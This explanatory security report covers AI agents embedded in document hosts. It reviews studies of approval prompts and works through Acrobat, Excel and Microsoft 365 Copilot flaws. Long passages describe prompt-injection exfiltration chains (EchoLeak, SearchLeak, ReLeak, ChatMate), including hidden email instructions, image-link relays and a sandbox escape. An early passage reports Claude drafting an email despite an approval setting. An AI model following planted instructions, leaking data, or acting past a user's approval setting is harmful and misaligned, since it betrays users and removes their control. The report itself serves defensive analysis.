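Products often ask the user to decide unclear cases, which avoids the work of writing a policy. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI with 21 research proposals. The commercial agents tended either to ask very often or to leave the decision to a language model that the user couldn't see or fully control.

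In Michael and Roesner's tests, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user who selects "Needs approval" should be able to rely on it. The products may have changed since those tests.

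People also approve things they shouldn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, and another had a model review them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

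The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that decided case by case, with a margin of error from 8 to 32 points. People with standing rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

Yan's counts imply that about 60% of unrequested actions got through with standing rules, and about 40% when people decided every case. People may have been more careless in a simulation than with their own money, but both rates are high enough to be a strong reason not to make an approval prompt the only barrier between a stranger's document and the clerk's mailbox.

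Professionals have similar trouble. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from agents. How closely they checked a request depended on its risk, but also on how much they trusted the agent and how rushed they were. The paper warns developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may just reflect fatigue. It also recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, because an agent that is denied one command may try another with the same effect.

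While a document is display-only, the host shouldn't prompt the clerk to approve the agent's actions. Instead, it should always block sending, paying and deleting, a rule the host's maker can set in advance. Prompts are more useful when the clerk starts a new task, such as forwarding the summary, and the host can then show the recipient and the exact text to be sent.

### Trust in the enforcing code

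All of these controls depend on the enforcement code being sound and on every action passing through it. AgentBound also relies on Docker, which runs its containers, and on the Linux kernel. ceLLMate relies on the browser and on the absence of malicious extensions. PORTICO needs an accurate catalogue of what each tool can do. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 research proposals included formal verification, a mathematical proof that the enforcement code follows its rules. They consider this worth attempting because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent.

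Sidik and Rokach found a way around their own control, AgentWarden, when they tested it with DeepAgents, another agent framework. One DeepAgents setting ran commands directly on the machine, without a tool call that AgentWarden could inspect, so AgentWarden never applied its rules to them.

A document host should check its agent's permissions in a separate process from the code that reads the document, so that an attacker who takes over the viewer with a malformed invoice doesn't also gain control of the agent's tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. In all four, the code that controls access to files had the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-processing code might be able to bypass the file checks as well. Acrobat's Protected Mode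 avoids this by running the broker in a separate process from the code that reads the PDF.

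## How a flaw in the host widens permissions

The controls described so far are all software, and any of them can contain flaws. Even if a host blocks everything the clerk's invoice could request, the supplier may still get into the clerk's files through certain kinds of flaw in the code that draws the page. How much the supplier can reach depends mostly on what the faulty component can do, and very little on the permissions the host gave the invoice.

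### A model of effective permissions

Let G be the set of permissions that the host grants to a document. Write each flaw as a rule A → B, which means that whoever holds all the permissions in A can obtain those in B. To find the effective permissions, start with G and keep applying the rules:

E₀ = G

Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ plus every B whose A lies within Eₖ

When a round adds nothing new, the result is the closure of G under the rules. If the list of permissions is finite, the process must end. The order in which the attacker uses the flaws doesn't affect the result, because no rule removes a permission.

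An attacker can't use a flaw without the access it requires, but another flaw may provide that access. The same mistake can therefore be harmless in one program and serious in another.

The rules should also cover ordinary features. If an assistant will search the mailbox for anyone who can get text into its prompt, "supply text" leads to "search the mailbox", even though no programmer made a mistake. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records in the same way.

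The model also needs a limit on B. Let H(c) be everything that component c holds or can reach: the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the login tokens it can use and the requests that other components accept from it. An attacker who takes over or misleads c gains at most H(c). If the attacker does this to several components, the limit is:

E ⊆ G ∪ H(c₁) ∪ H(c₂) ∪ …

In words, the effective permissions can't exceed the original grant plus what those components hold. The size of H(c) doesn't depend on the size of G, so an invoice that may only appear on the screen gains as much from a flaw in the drawing component as a form that may also run scripts.

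A company can shrink the closure by installing a fix, which deletes a rule, or by reducing H(c), which is what component c holds. Reducing H(c) also helps against latent vulnerabilities, which nobody can fix yet.

The closure is a worst case because it treats every rule as certain to work. Real exploits often fail, and models follow hidden instructions only some of the time.

### The invoice with one flaw, then two

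Suppose the clerk opens the invoice in a PDF reader built like Acrobat's Protected Mode, with a restricted process that draws the page and a broker that holds the clerk's full permissions. An assistant in the side panel can search the clerk's mail, and it accepts commands only from the broker. The clerk hasn't asked the assistant for anything, so G contains one permission, to have the page drawn.

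Now add two invented flaws:

- **Image flaw:** whoever can have an image drawn can run code in the drawing process.
- **Broker flaw:** whoever can run code in the drawing process can make the broker carry out requests that it should refuse.

| Flaws present | What the supplier can bring about | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | The reader draws the page | Everything else |
| Broker flaw only | The reader draws the page | Everything else, because the supplier has no code running that could send the broker a request |
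| Image flaw only | The supplier's code runs in the drawing process and reads the other PDFs the clerk has open | The clerk's other files and the mailbox |
| Both | The broker opens any file the clerk could open, and orders the assistant to search the mail | Only what the clerk can't reach either |

Suppose the developer then lets the clerk right-click a paragraph to ask for an explanation, and the drawing process sends that request straight to the assistant. The new feature contains no mistake, but an attacker can now reach the mailbox through the image flaw without also needing the broker flaw. This works only because the assistant can search mail.

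Real attacks often combine flaws like this. Zero Day Initiative's *Adobe Acrobat Reader DC JBIG2 File Parsing Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a mistake in how Acrobat reads one image format. By itself, the mistake only lets a malicious file read memory it shouldn't. But an attacker who can also exploit other flaws can use the leak to run code, because leaked memory can reveal where the program keeps its code, a location that operating systems randomise to make takeovers harder. In its September bulletin for Acrobat, Adobe (2026) scores each memory-exposure flaw at 5.5, or medium, but that score doesn't account for what an attacker could do by combining the flaw with others.

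### The chance of at least one usable flaw

A page passes through many components on its way to the screen, including a parser, a font engine, a script engine and a decoder for each image format. The attacker needs a flaw in only one of them to get into the process they share. If each of n components has a probability p of containing a flaw that the attacker can use, and the components are independent, the chance of at least one usable flaw is:

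P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 10, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 20 components it would be about 33%, and with 10 components each half as likely to have a usable flaw, about 10%. These numbers are illustrative.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because components of one program often share code, programmers and testing tools. If the components were either all sound or all flawed, the chance of at least one flaw would be only 2%. The chance can't exceed n × p, which is 20% here, whatever the dependence between components, so assuming independence gives an answer near the top of the range.

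The September bulletin gives an idea of how many flaws a mature PDF reader can contain, though nobody can determine p from a list of fixes. Adobe fixed 32 flaws in that update, 18 of which could let an attacker run code. Adobe knew of no attacks that used any of the 32.

An assistant adds its own components, such as the panel that displays its answers and the code that extracts text for it. Going from ten components to thirteen would raise the illustrative chance from 18% to 23%. The permissions the assistant brings into the program are probably a greater danger than this modest increase.

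### Excel and Copilot's Agent mode

Four flaws that vendors fixed in 2026 show the model at work. Only one of them, CVE-2026-26144 in Excel, involved an AI agent.

The author of a workbook may supply cells, formulas and formatting. Copilot's Agent mode may carry out multi-step tasks in the workbook for the user. Neither permission includes sending the user's data to a stranger.

The flaw was cross-site scripting, an old problem on websites. It occurs when a program puts somebody else's text into a web page without first making it harmless, so the browser treats the text as part of the page's code. Desktop programs can have it too, because many draw parts of their windows as web pages.

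In its advisory of 10 March, Microsoft (2026) says that an attacker could "cause Copilot Agent mode to exfiltrate data via unintended network egress", and calls this a zero-click attack. Microsoft doesn't say which part of Excel contained the flaw or what data could leak. It credits an anonymous finder. Microsoft knew of no attacks and thought them unlikely. Customers had to install an update to Microsoft 365 Apps for Enterprise.

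Journalists filled in the missing steps in different ways:

- TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026) describes malicious input that tells Copilot to send data out, and claims that viewing the file in the preview pane is enough.
- PC Perspective's *Leveraging Copilot In Excel To Steal Data Without Any User Interaction* (2026) suggests a modified SharePoint or Teams link, but acknowledges that nobody has explained exactly how the attack works.
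- heise online's *Microsoft Patchday* reports that attackers could bypass the sandbox around Agent mode.

Microsoft's advisory contains none of these details, and it denies the one about the preview pane: "No, the Preview Pane is not an attack vector." TechRadar may have mixed up several flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) and heise online both link the preview pane to two other Office flaws from the same day, CVE-2026-26110 and CVE-2026-26113.

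It is still unclear whether the victim has to do anything for the attack to work. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26144* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, lists two official scores. Microsoft scored the flaw 7.5 on the assumption that the user does nothing, while NVD scored it 4.7 on the assumption that the user has to act. Under CVSS, opening a malicious file normally counts as user interaction, and Adobe scores its Acrobat flaws that way. If the victim has to open the workbook, NVD's assumption is right and "zero-click" means only that no further click is needed. If not, Microsoft hasn't explained how the attack starts.

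The role of prompt injection matters more for defence. The script may only have opened a way to send data out, so that the attacker also needed a hidden instruction to make the model use it. A model that ignored such instructions would then have prevented the theft. Or the script may have operated Agent mode directly, as if the user had clicked its buttons, in which case the model's resistance to hidden instructions would not have helped. Microsoft hasn't said which happened, so a company should plan for both.

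Zero Day Initiative thinks the attacker probably got only data that the logged-on user could already see. That is to be expected, because the flaw gave access to the agent, which had the user's permissions. Judging by the word "unintended" in its statement, Microsoft hadn't meant the agent to be able to send data out that way, so a customer who reviewed the agent's official permissions wouldn't have found it.

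The update removed the flaw. For companies that couldn't install it immediately, TechRadar suggested restricting Excel's outbound connections or turning off the agent. Either measure would reduce H(c) until they installed the update.

### An ordinary PDF script with privileged functions

Among the functions that Acrobat reserves for trusted scripts and documents is one that reads files from the disk, as Moonlock's *CISA warns* notes.

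That boundary had failed before. Certified documents carry a signature from their author and, in Adobe's programs, could run high-privileged scripts. PDF Insecurity's *Attacks on PDF Certification* (2021) reports that Acrobat would also run such scripts when someone else had added them after certification.

CVE-2026-34621 let an ordinary PDF cross the boundary without a certificate. The flaw was prototype pollution. JavaScript objects take many of their properties from a shared template, called the prototype. If untrusted code can alter the prototype, it can change how trusted code behaves when that code uses an object based on it. In the model's terms, being able to "run an ordinary script" led to being able to "use privileged functions".

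*EXPMON detected sophisticated zero-day fingerprinting attack targeting Adobe Reader users* (Li, 2026) analyses a PDF that used the flaw. Haifei Li helped create EXPMON, which opens suspicious files in isolation and monitors what they do. When the victim opened this PDF, a script collected details such as the language, the operating system version and the file's location, and sent them to the attackers' server. The server could reply with more code. Li never received any, and suspected that the attackers sent it only to victims who interested them.

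Li then changed the sample to contact his own server. Reader ran a harmless script that the server sent back, and in another test it sent him an image from a Windows system folder. Li concludes that the flaw could expose a wide range of sensitive local data, but the image is weak evidence that an attacker could read the clerk's contracts, because Protected Mode blocks Reader from most of the clerk's own files but not from folders that every user of the machine can read. Li says that the script could read only what the sandboxed process could reach. The sandbox didn't stop the attackers from sending that data out.

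Adobe (2026) issued an emergency fix on 11 April, four days after Li's post, and said the flaw could let an attacker run code of their choice. Adobe first scored it 9.6, then lowered this to 8.6 because the victim has to open a file, which CVSS treats as a local attack even if the file came by email. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Adobe Acrobat security advisory (AV26-340)* (2026) records that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 13 April. Help Net Security's *Acrobat Reader zero-day exploited in the wild for many months* relays the malware researcher Giuseppe Massaro's view that the targets were probably Russian-speaking organisations in government, energy or infrastructure, because two samples displayed Russian documents about gas supply and emergency response.

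The fix closed one path from ordinary scripts to privileged functions, but the September bulletin lists another prototype pollution flaw in Acrobat, CVE-2026-81994, which could let a malicious PDF read files outside its permitted area.

### A malicious image

The PDF Li analysed began with a script, so turning off JavaScript in Acrobat would presumably have stopped it. Turning off scripts makes sense for display-only documents, but it isn't enough, as CVE-2026-81983 shows.

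The document in this case had about the smallest permission possible, which was to have Acrobat draw its images. Intruder's *CVE-2026-81983* (2026) quotes posts saying that researchers at the security company Remedio found an integer overflow in Acrobat's image-processing code. An integer overflow happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside for it, so the program stores a wrong and often much smaller number. If the program uses that number to reserve memory for a picture, it may reserve too little and write the rest of the picture over other data. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten may be able to make the program run their code. According to one of the posts, a PDF of 745 bytes, less than a page of plain text, triggers the flaw.

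According to Adobe's description, the attacker's code runs with the current user's permissions once the victim opens a malicious file. What the code can access depends on the sandbox. In the free Reader, it should start inside Protected Mode's restricted process. In Acrobat Pro with both sandboxes off, it could open everything the clerk can open. The attacker would gain much more in that case, although both programs would have the same flaw and the same score of 7.8.

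Adobe fixed the flaw on 8 September and knew of no attacks. Three months earlier, Zero Day Initiative's *Adobe Acrobat Reader DC TIF File Parsing Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution* (2026) had described another flaw in the program, an integer overflow in the code that reads TIF images, which could also let an attacker run code.

Flaws in font handling can cause the same problem. In 2024, researchers found CVE-2024-4367 in PDF.js, Mozilla's PDF viewer, which is built into Firefox and also installed on many websites. A missing check in the font code let a malicious PDF run JavaScript in the viewer, although fonts are only supposed to describe the shapes of letters. On a website with its own copy of the viewer, the script could run under the site's origin and so act as the logged-in user. Mozilla fixed the viewer that May, but the websites had to update their own copies.

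Other PDF viewers had related flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that researchers at Novee, a security company, had found them using a system of several language models. In several scenarios, an attacker needed only one malicious PDF or link to act under a trusted origin or through a server behind the viewer. Possible results included taking over a user's account and running code on the server. In the model, H(c) for a viewer on a website includes whatever the site lets its own pages do, which may be much more than displaying a document requires.

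### Acrobat's Chrome extension and WhatsApp Web

Adobe also makes an Acrobat extension for Chrome, installed in about 329 million browsers. In June 2026 the extension gained a feature for working on PDFs in WhatsApp Web, the browser version of the messaging service. For this, it needed permission to change WhatsApp's page. Other websites had no such permission, because the browser separates pages by origin.

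Guardio's *HermeticReader* describes how a malicious website could use the extension to get around that separation. Any site could get messages to the extension's background program, which never checked where they came from. By exploiting this and several other small mistakes, the malicious site could switch on the WhatsApp feature and give it commands, making the extension a confused deputy.

The attacker could obtain the text WhatsApp Web was displaying, including the chat list, contact names, message previews and the open conversation. Guardio also describes how the attacker could replace the QR code that links a new device to an account, so that a user who scanned it would link the attacker's device. SC Media's *Adobe Acrobat extension vulnerability allowed WhatsApp data theft* (2026) describes this takeover as more severe but less likely.

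WhatsApp's Content Security Policy limited the damage by blocking scripts that the attacker tried to insert, so the attacker couldn't run code as WhatsApp. But the policy didn't restrict where forms could send their contents, and the attacker used a form to send the text out. The policy for MCP Apps doesn't restrict this either.

*CVE-2026-48294* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 7.4 and notes that the victim has to visit a malicious or compromised page. Guardio found the flaws within hours of the feature's release by using an AI system to compare the new version of the extension with the old one. Adobe released a fix over a weekend, and most browsers installed it automatically. Guardio saw no sign that anyone had used the flaws in an attack.

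Each mistake in the chain looks minor by itself. A website gained something useful only by combining them all, so a reviewer who rated them one at a time could easily have given them all low priority.

### What the Acrobat flaws imply for an agent

The three Acrobat flaws aren't evidence that attackers can command an agent through a PDF. Neither Li nor Guardio describes an attack on Acrobat's AI assistant, and Adobe's bulletins don't mention one. SOCRadar, a security company, notes that a button in the WhatsApp feature opens Acrobat's full set of tools, which for subscribers includes the assistant. But features in the same menu don't necessarily have the same permissions, and Guardio's attack reached WhatsApp's page, not the assistant.

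They do show that content which someone only wants to look at can reach powerful parts of the host. An agent in the same host would be one more powerful part. How much it would add depends on how far the attacker has already got:

| What the attacker controls | What they can do without an agent | What an agent with mail search could add |
|---|---|---|
| Only the document's text | Mislead the reader | A mail search, if the model follows a hidden instruction |
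| The sandboxed drawing process | Read open PDFs and perhaps send them out | A mail search, if the host accepts orders to the agent from that process |
| A program with the clerk's full permissions | Open the clerk's files and use the clerk's logins | Mostly speed in finding what is valuable |

The agent matters most in the middle row because an attacker in a sandbox can't reach the mail directly, and the agent may be the easiest way out. An attacker with the clerk's full permissions can usually reach the mail anyway. The drawing process should be able to supply a page for the agent to read, but the host should accept an order only if a separate process confirms that it came from the clerk's click or typing. Adobe's extension lacked such a check on its messages.

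Taking mail search away from an agent beside a display-only document reduces what an attacker can gain from a flaw, including one the vendor doesn't yet know about. A vendor could reply that this is ordinary software security, and that the remedy is to fix flaws, not to weaken the agent. Vendors did fix all four flaws here, and Adobe was especially quick with the extension. But vendors can fix only the flaws they know about, and attackers were using CVE-2026-34621 before Adobe knew about it.

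The Excel flaw could have caused harm even if the agent's permissions had been narrow. An agent that could read only the open workbook could still have leaked it, and that workbook might have been the company's budget. The limit on outbound traffic was weak because a flaw in Excel could bypass it. A company firewall rule that blocks Excel from contacting unknown addresses doesn't depend on Excel's code, so it could have worked even while the flaw was unpatched.

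## How data left Microsoft 365 Copilot despite its limits

Microsoft has published little about how the Excel flaw worked. Four other flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which their discoverers named EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak, are much better documented. In tests of each one, researchers got data out of the assistant despite the limits Microsoft had set to prevent it. Microsoft has fixed all four.

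*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw that leaked data from Copilot, dating from February 2024. A phishing email caused Copilot to search the victim's inbox and hide what it found inside a link, and the data left only if the victim clicked that link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but within a year of the original report, another team had found a way to extract data without a click.

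### EchoLeak and the list of allowed image sources

Suppose a stranger sends an accounts clerk an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the clerk never opens it. A week later the clerk asks Copilot how to record a colleague's leave, and Copilot searches the clerk's mail and files for relevant material. If the search returns the stranger's email, Copilot adds its text to the prompt alongside internal documents.

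Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, showed in January 2025 that such an email could get Copilot to pick out the most sensitive item in its context and put it into the address of an image. When the browser loaded the image, the data left. The flaw is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how four safeguards failed:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
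|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | To keep injected instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
| Filter on Copilot's answers | To remove outside links and images | It missed a less common way of writing them |
| Content Security Policy | To let the browser load images only from listed addresses | One listed address belonged to a Teams service that fetches other addresses on request |
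| References to sources | To show the user where an answer came from | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed. Teams then fetched the address inside that request, which pointed to the attacker's server and contained the stolen text. The policy did not block this because the browser never contacted the attacker's server directly.

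*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) prints the list of allowed image sources. The list has about thirty different entries, including Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Several entries cover every address under a domain. These also admit services that the list's author may never have considered. Aim Labs first found a relay in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams relay didn't require an invitation.

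Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more powerful program to open files for it. The more powerful program is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and EchoLeak used two. Copilot had the user's access to company data, and the Teams service had access to the internet. In the model of effective permissions, a service that fetches any address adds the whole internet to what an attacker can reach.

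The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the chat and files Copilot had just looked up. It needed no click, but it worked only if the victim asked Copilot something and Copilot's search found the email. Aim Labs made the search more likely to find it by covering many everyday office subjects in one long message.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3, and the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft reported no known attacks. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's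 context in some cases.

### SearchLeak and Bing

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that relayed data through Bing. It targeted Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through an organisation's mail, meetings and files. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that already contained a search query, and Copilot treated the query as instructions and carried them out.

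This gets around controls such as FIDES that trust the user's messages by default, because the attacker's text arrives as if the user had written it. Even a model that ignored every instruction in documents would have followed the attacker's instructions.

As a safeguard against images, Microsoft converted any web code in Copilot's answers to plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard took effect. The request went to Bing's image search, an allowed address, and Bing fetched the attacker's address to examine the picture.

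In the published example, the attack extracted an email's subject line, which contained a security code. Varonis says the attack could also have reached message text, calendar entries and files. This is plausible because Copilot had the same access to them as the victim, but the example only shows the extraction of a subject line.

Varonis notes that the attack needed all three mistakes (the query that became an instruction, the late clean-up and the Bing relay) but doesn't say which of them Microsoft fixed. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical on its own scale. The CVSS scores were lower, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot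 Enterprise* confirms that users didn't have to do anything to get the fix. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks when Varonis disclosed the flaw.

Varonis advises security teams to check whether their lists of allowed addresses include any service that fetches other addresses on request. This is good advice for a company's own web pages, but customers can't apply it to Copilot's page because Microsoft writes the list for that page.

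Aim Labs had become Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, by the time Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click ways to get data out of Copilot, in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026. Bing was involved again. All three attacks started with an email to the victim. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the email could stay unread in the inbox until an ordinary request caused Copilot to look it up.

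One of the routes, CVE-2026-124115, again put data into an image address and used Bing as the relay. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report, says the channel resembles SearchLeak's, except that SearchLeak needed a click. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, at most ten weeks after Varonis announced that SearchLeak was fixed. Microsoft may have closed one Bing function and missed another, or repaired a different part of the chain and left Bing as it was. Either way, Microsoft had not removed every relay by late July, despite a well-publicised warning about Bing in June.

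### A file that leaks without anyone opening it

ReLeak's second route, CVE-2026-124132, used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, rather than an image or a browser. In Cato's tests, the email got Copilot to save a file in OneDrive or SharePoint with a link that contained confidential data. According to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, Microsoft's background processes then picked up the link and sent the data to the outside server. The request arrived between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, and the user never opened the file.

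Storage services commonly read new files to build previews or search indexes, and may do so long before a person opens them. If the service also follows links in those files, an agent that is allowed to save files can in effect send data out. A Content Security Policy can't stop this, because it controls only what the browser does, and closing the chat doesn't stop it either.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. A hidden instruction in an email caused the agent to search the user's Gmail and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or their company's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

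A company firewall that blocks unknown addresses might have contained the Excel flaw, but it can't block a request that Microsoft's data centre sends. Such requests are also hard for investigators to detect. Nexo Causal suggests comparing outside emails, Copilot's answers and searches, and the browser's requests to external domains. But with the image route, the browser's request goes to Bing and looks like ordinary traffic, and with the saved file there may be no browser request at all.

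### The code sandbox and the machine beneath it

Copilot also has a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run short programs, for instance to add up a spreadsheet or draw a chart. Microsoft says in its documentation that the code runs in isolated virtual machines (simulated computers) and that the system deletes each machine after use. It also says that these machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic", and that this prevents data theft.

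Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how researcher Ori Lahav got past this limit. He found no working internet connection from inside the sandbox, but he could reach a service belonging to Azure Container Runtime, a component that several Microsoft cloud products share. The service accepted requests without checking who sent them, and it had a path-traversal flaw. In path traversal, a program builds a file's location from a name that someone else supplies, and that name contains directions to a different folder.

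Using this flaw and some others, Lahav could write files on the machine underneath the sandbox and eventually run his own code there. Microsoft had cut the sandbox off from the internet, but the machine underneath had access because it needed to download software and contact Azure's control systems. Azure's isolation between customers kept other customers' data out of reach.

At first Lahav could take only data that passed through the sandbox, such as an uploaded spreadsheet, which excluded the mailbox. But Copilot reads the output of the programs it runs, and a hidden instruction in the victim's document told it to treat that output as further instructions. An attacker could then send Copilot repeated requests that used the victim's access to mail, files and calendar, and read the answers. Rubrik calls this remote prompt execution. An agent therefore needs to trust a program's output no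 more than the file the program processed.

The victim had to upload a malicious Word document to Copilot and ask for help with it, so ChatMate was not a zero-click attack. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Rubrik recorded its demonstration. Rubrik says the connection to the attacker in the recording is simulated and everything else is real.

Lahav reported his findings on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed a weakness inside the sandbox on 19 March and the escape to the underlying machine in mid-April. It assigned the escape the identifier CVE-2026-32193, rated its severity 8.8 and paid a $48,000 reward. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, dates the patch to June. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* reports on Rubrik's November briefing in Tokyo. It agrees with Rubrik that the fix came in April, and adds that Microsoft made it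 on its own servers. At the briefing, Lahav said that AI sandboxes are in principle the same as older ones, and that this one had exposed more to attack than it needed to.

In January 2026, customers were already reporting that Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails that company policies should have kept from it. The path-traversal flaw was very likely present that month too, because Lahav had found it at least a month before he worked out how to exploit it. An attacker with a working version of ChatMate might have been able to ask for the emails that administrators believed they had excluded.

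Microsoft has also extended the code interpreter, which originally worked on files that the user had uploaded or attached, to files that Copilot finds through its own search. Its product notice *Files found via Chat search can be now analyzed by code interpreter* (2025) listed the change as launched by April 2026. A stranger's document may now reach the interpreter without anyone having chosen it.

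The third ReLeak route, CVE-2026-78501, also went through the interpreter. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers broke its network isolation and sent data out directly. The documented ban on outbound traffic had failed again, several months after the ChatMate repairs. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6, revised from 7.4. Companies can give the same interpreter to agents they build in Copilot Studio, where Microsoft also promises constraints that prevent network access. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

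Microsoft released the three ReLeak fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. The published dates don't show which fix applies to which route. As of 3 December, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

### Whether the model, the renderer or the infrastructure was at fault

Most of these attacks needed a model that follows planted instructions and some route by which data could leave. The part that failed on the way out differed:

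| Finding | Would ignoring planted instructions have stopped it? | Fault in displaying the answer | Fault in the services behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | A filter missed one kind of image link | Teams fetched the attacker's address |
| SearchLeak | No, because they arrived as the user's own search | The browser drew the image before the clean-up | Bing fetched the attacker's address |
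| ChatMate | Yes, for Copilot users | None | A shared component gave access to a connected machine |
| ReLeak, image | Yes | The browser loaded the image | Bing fetched the attacker's address |
| ReLeak, saved file | Yes | None | A background service followed a link |
| ReLeak, code | Yes | None | The sandbox let traffic out |

Every row has an entry in the right-hand column, so a company that runs an assistant has good reason to treat these as infrastructure flaws first, especially because engineers know how to repair a service that fetches the wrong address but not yet how to make a model reliably ignore planted instructions. The ChatMate flaw would have been serious even without Copilot, because Azure customers' own applications could run on machines with the same component.

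But repairing the infrastructure doesn't change the model. Microsoft changed its filters after EchoLeak, yet a year later Copilot still looked up an unread email from a stranger and acted on it. Antipov attributes the new leaks partly to the assistant's growing abilities, which created more ways to get data out using the same weakness. In 2025 the researchers used an image. By 2026 Copilot could also save files and run code, and they used those abilities too. The ReLeak fixes close three known routes, but any new feature that can cause a network request may open another.

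Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant answer from internal material by default and use outside messages only when the user asks for them, without mixing the two. The clerk's question about leave would then never bring up the stranger's email. But Copilot also couldn't compare a supplier's message with the company's own records in one answer, which is a job people buy it for. The paper also includes a grid showing which defences should stop which steps. Reddy and Gujral describe the results as coming from tests but acknowledge that they ran no experiments, so the grid is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

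The display-only invoice involves hardly any trade-off, because a summary doesn't need mail search, outside images, saved files or a code interpreter, and each of these attacks used at least one of them. Enterprise search, however, is useless without access to the company's data, so the host has to make sure that a link can't issue a request in the user's name.

### The finders' accounts and Microsoft's

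The companies behind these findings sell security products, and some of their claims need discounting. Ravia's post calls EchoLeak the first practical attack that criminals could use on this kind of application, and ends by promoting Aim's guardrails. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Fiehler (2026), in *Phantom Keystrokes*, a post on Rubrik's site, says that ChatMate would be "relatively easy to do". Using the finished exploit may be easy, but finding it was clearly hard, since Lahav writes that he got stuck several times and set the project aside for a month.

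Microsoft's conduct, however, supports the central claims. It assigned CVE numbers, changed its services and paid for the ChatMate report. It also gave EchoLeak a higher severity score than NVD did, which a company trying to play down a flaw would be unlikely to do. According to Microsoft's documentation, the code interpreter allows no outbound traffic. That describes the permissions Microsoft meant to grant, but two teams showed that the effective permissions were wider.

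No real attacks have been reported in any of the four cases. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and Rubrik's account of ChatMate doesn't mention any victims. Customers can't easily check this, because when Teams, Bing or a background service sends the data, the clearest record of the request is in Microsoft's own logs. Microsoft can search those logs, but it has an interest in finding no evidence of an attack.

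Cato's staff directed AI agents to write test cases for ReLeak, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Criminals can set up the same kind of search, so they may soon not need a researcher's patience to find similar attacks.

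## How long flaws stay open, and how to limit an agent in the meantime

Published dates for some of the flaws in Acrobat, Copilot and ChatGPT show how long a flaw can stay open before the vendor fixes it:

| Flaw | First known use or report | Fix | Days between | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobat zero-day, CVE-2026-34621 | 28 November 2025 (use) | 11 April 2026 | 134 | Adobe, then each user or IT department |
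| EchoLeak | January 2025 (report) | May 2025 | About four months | Microsoft |
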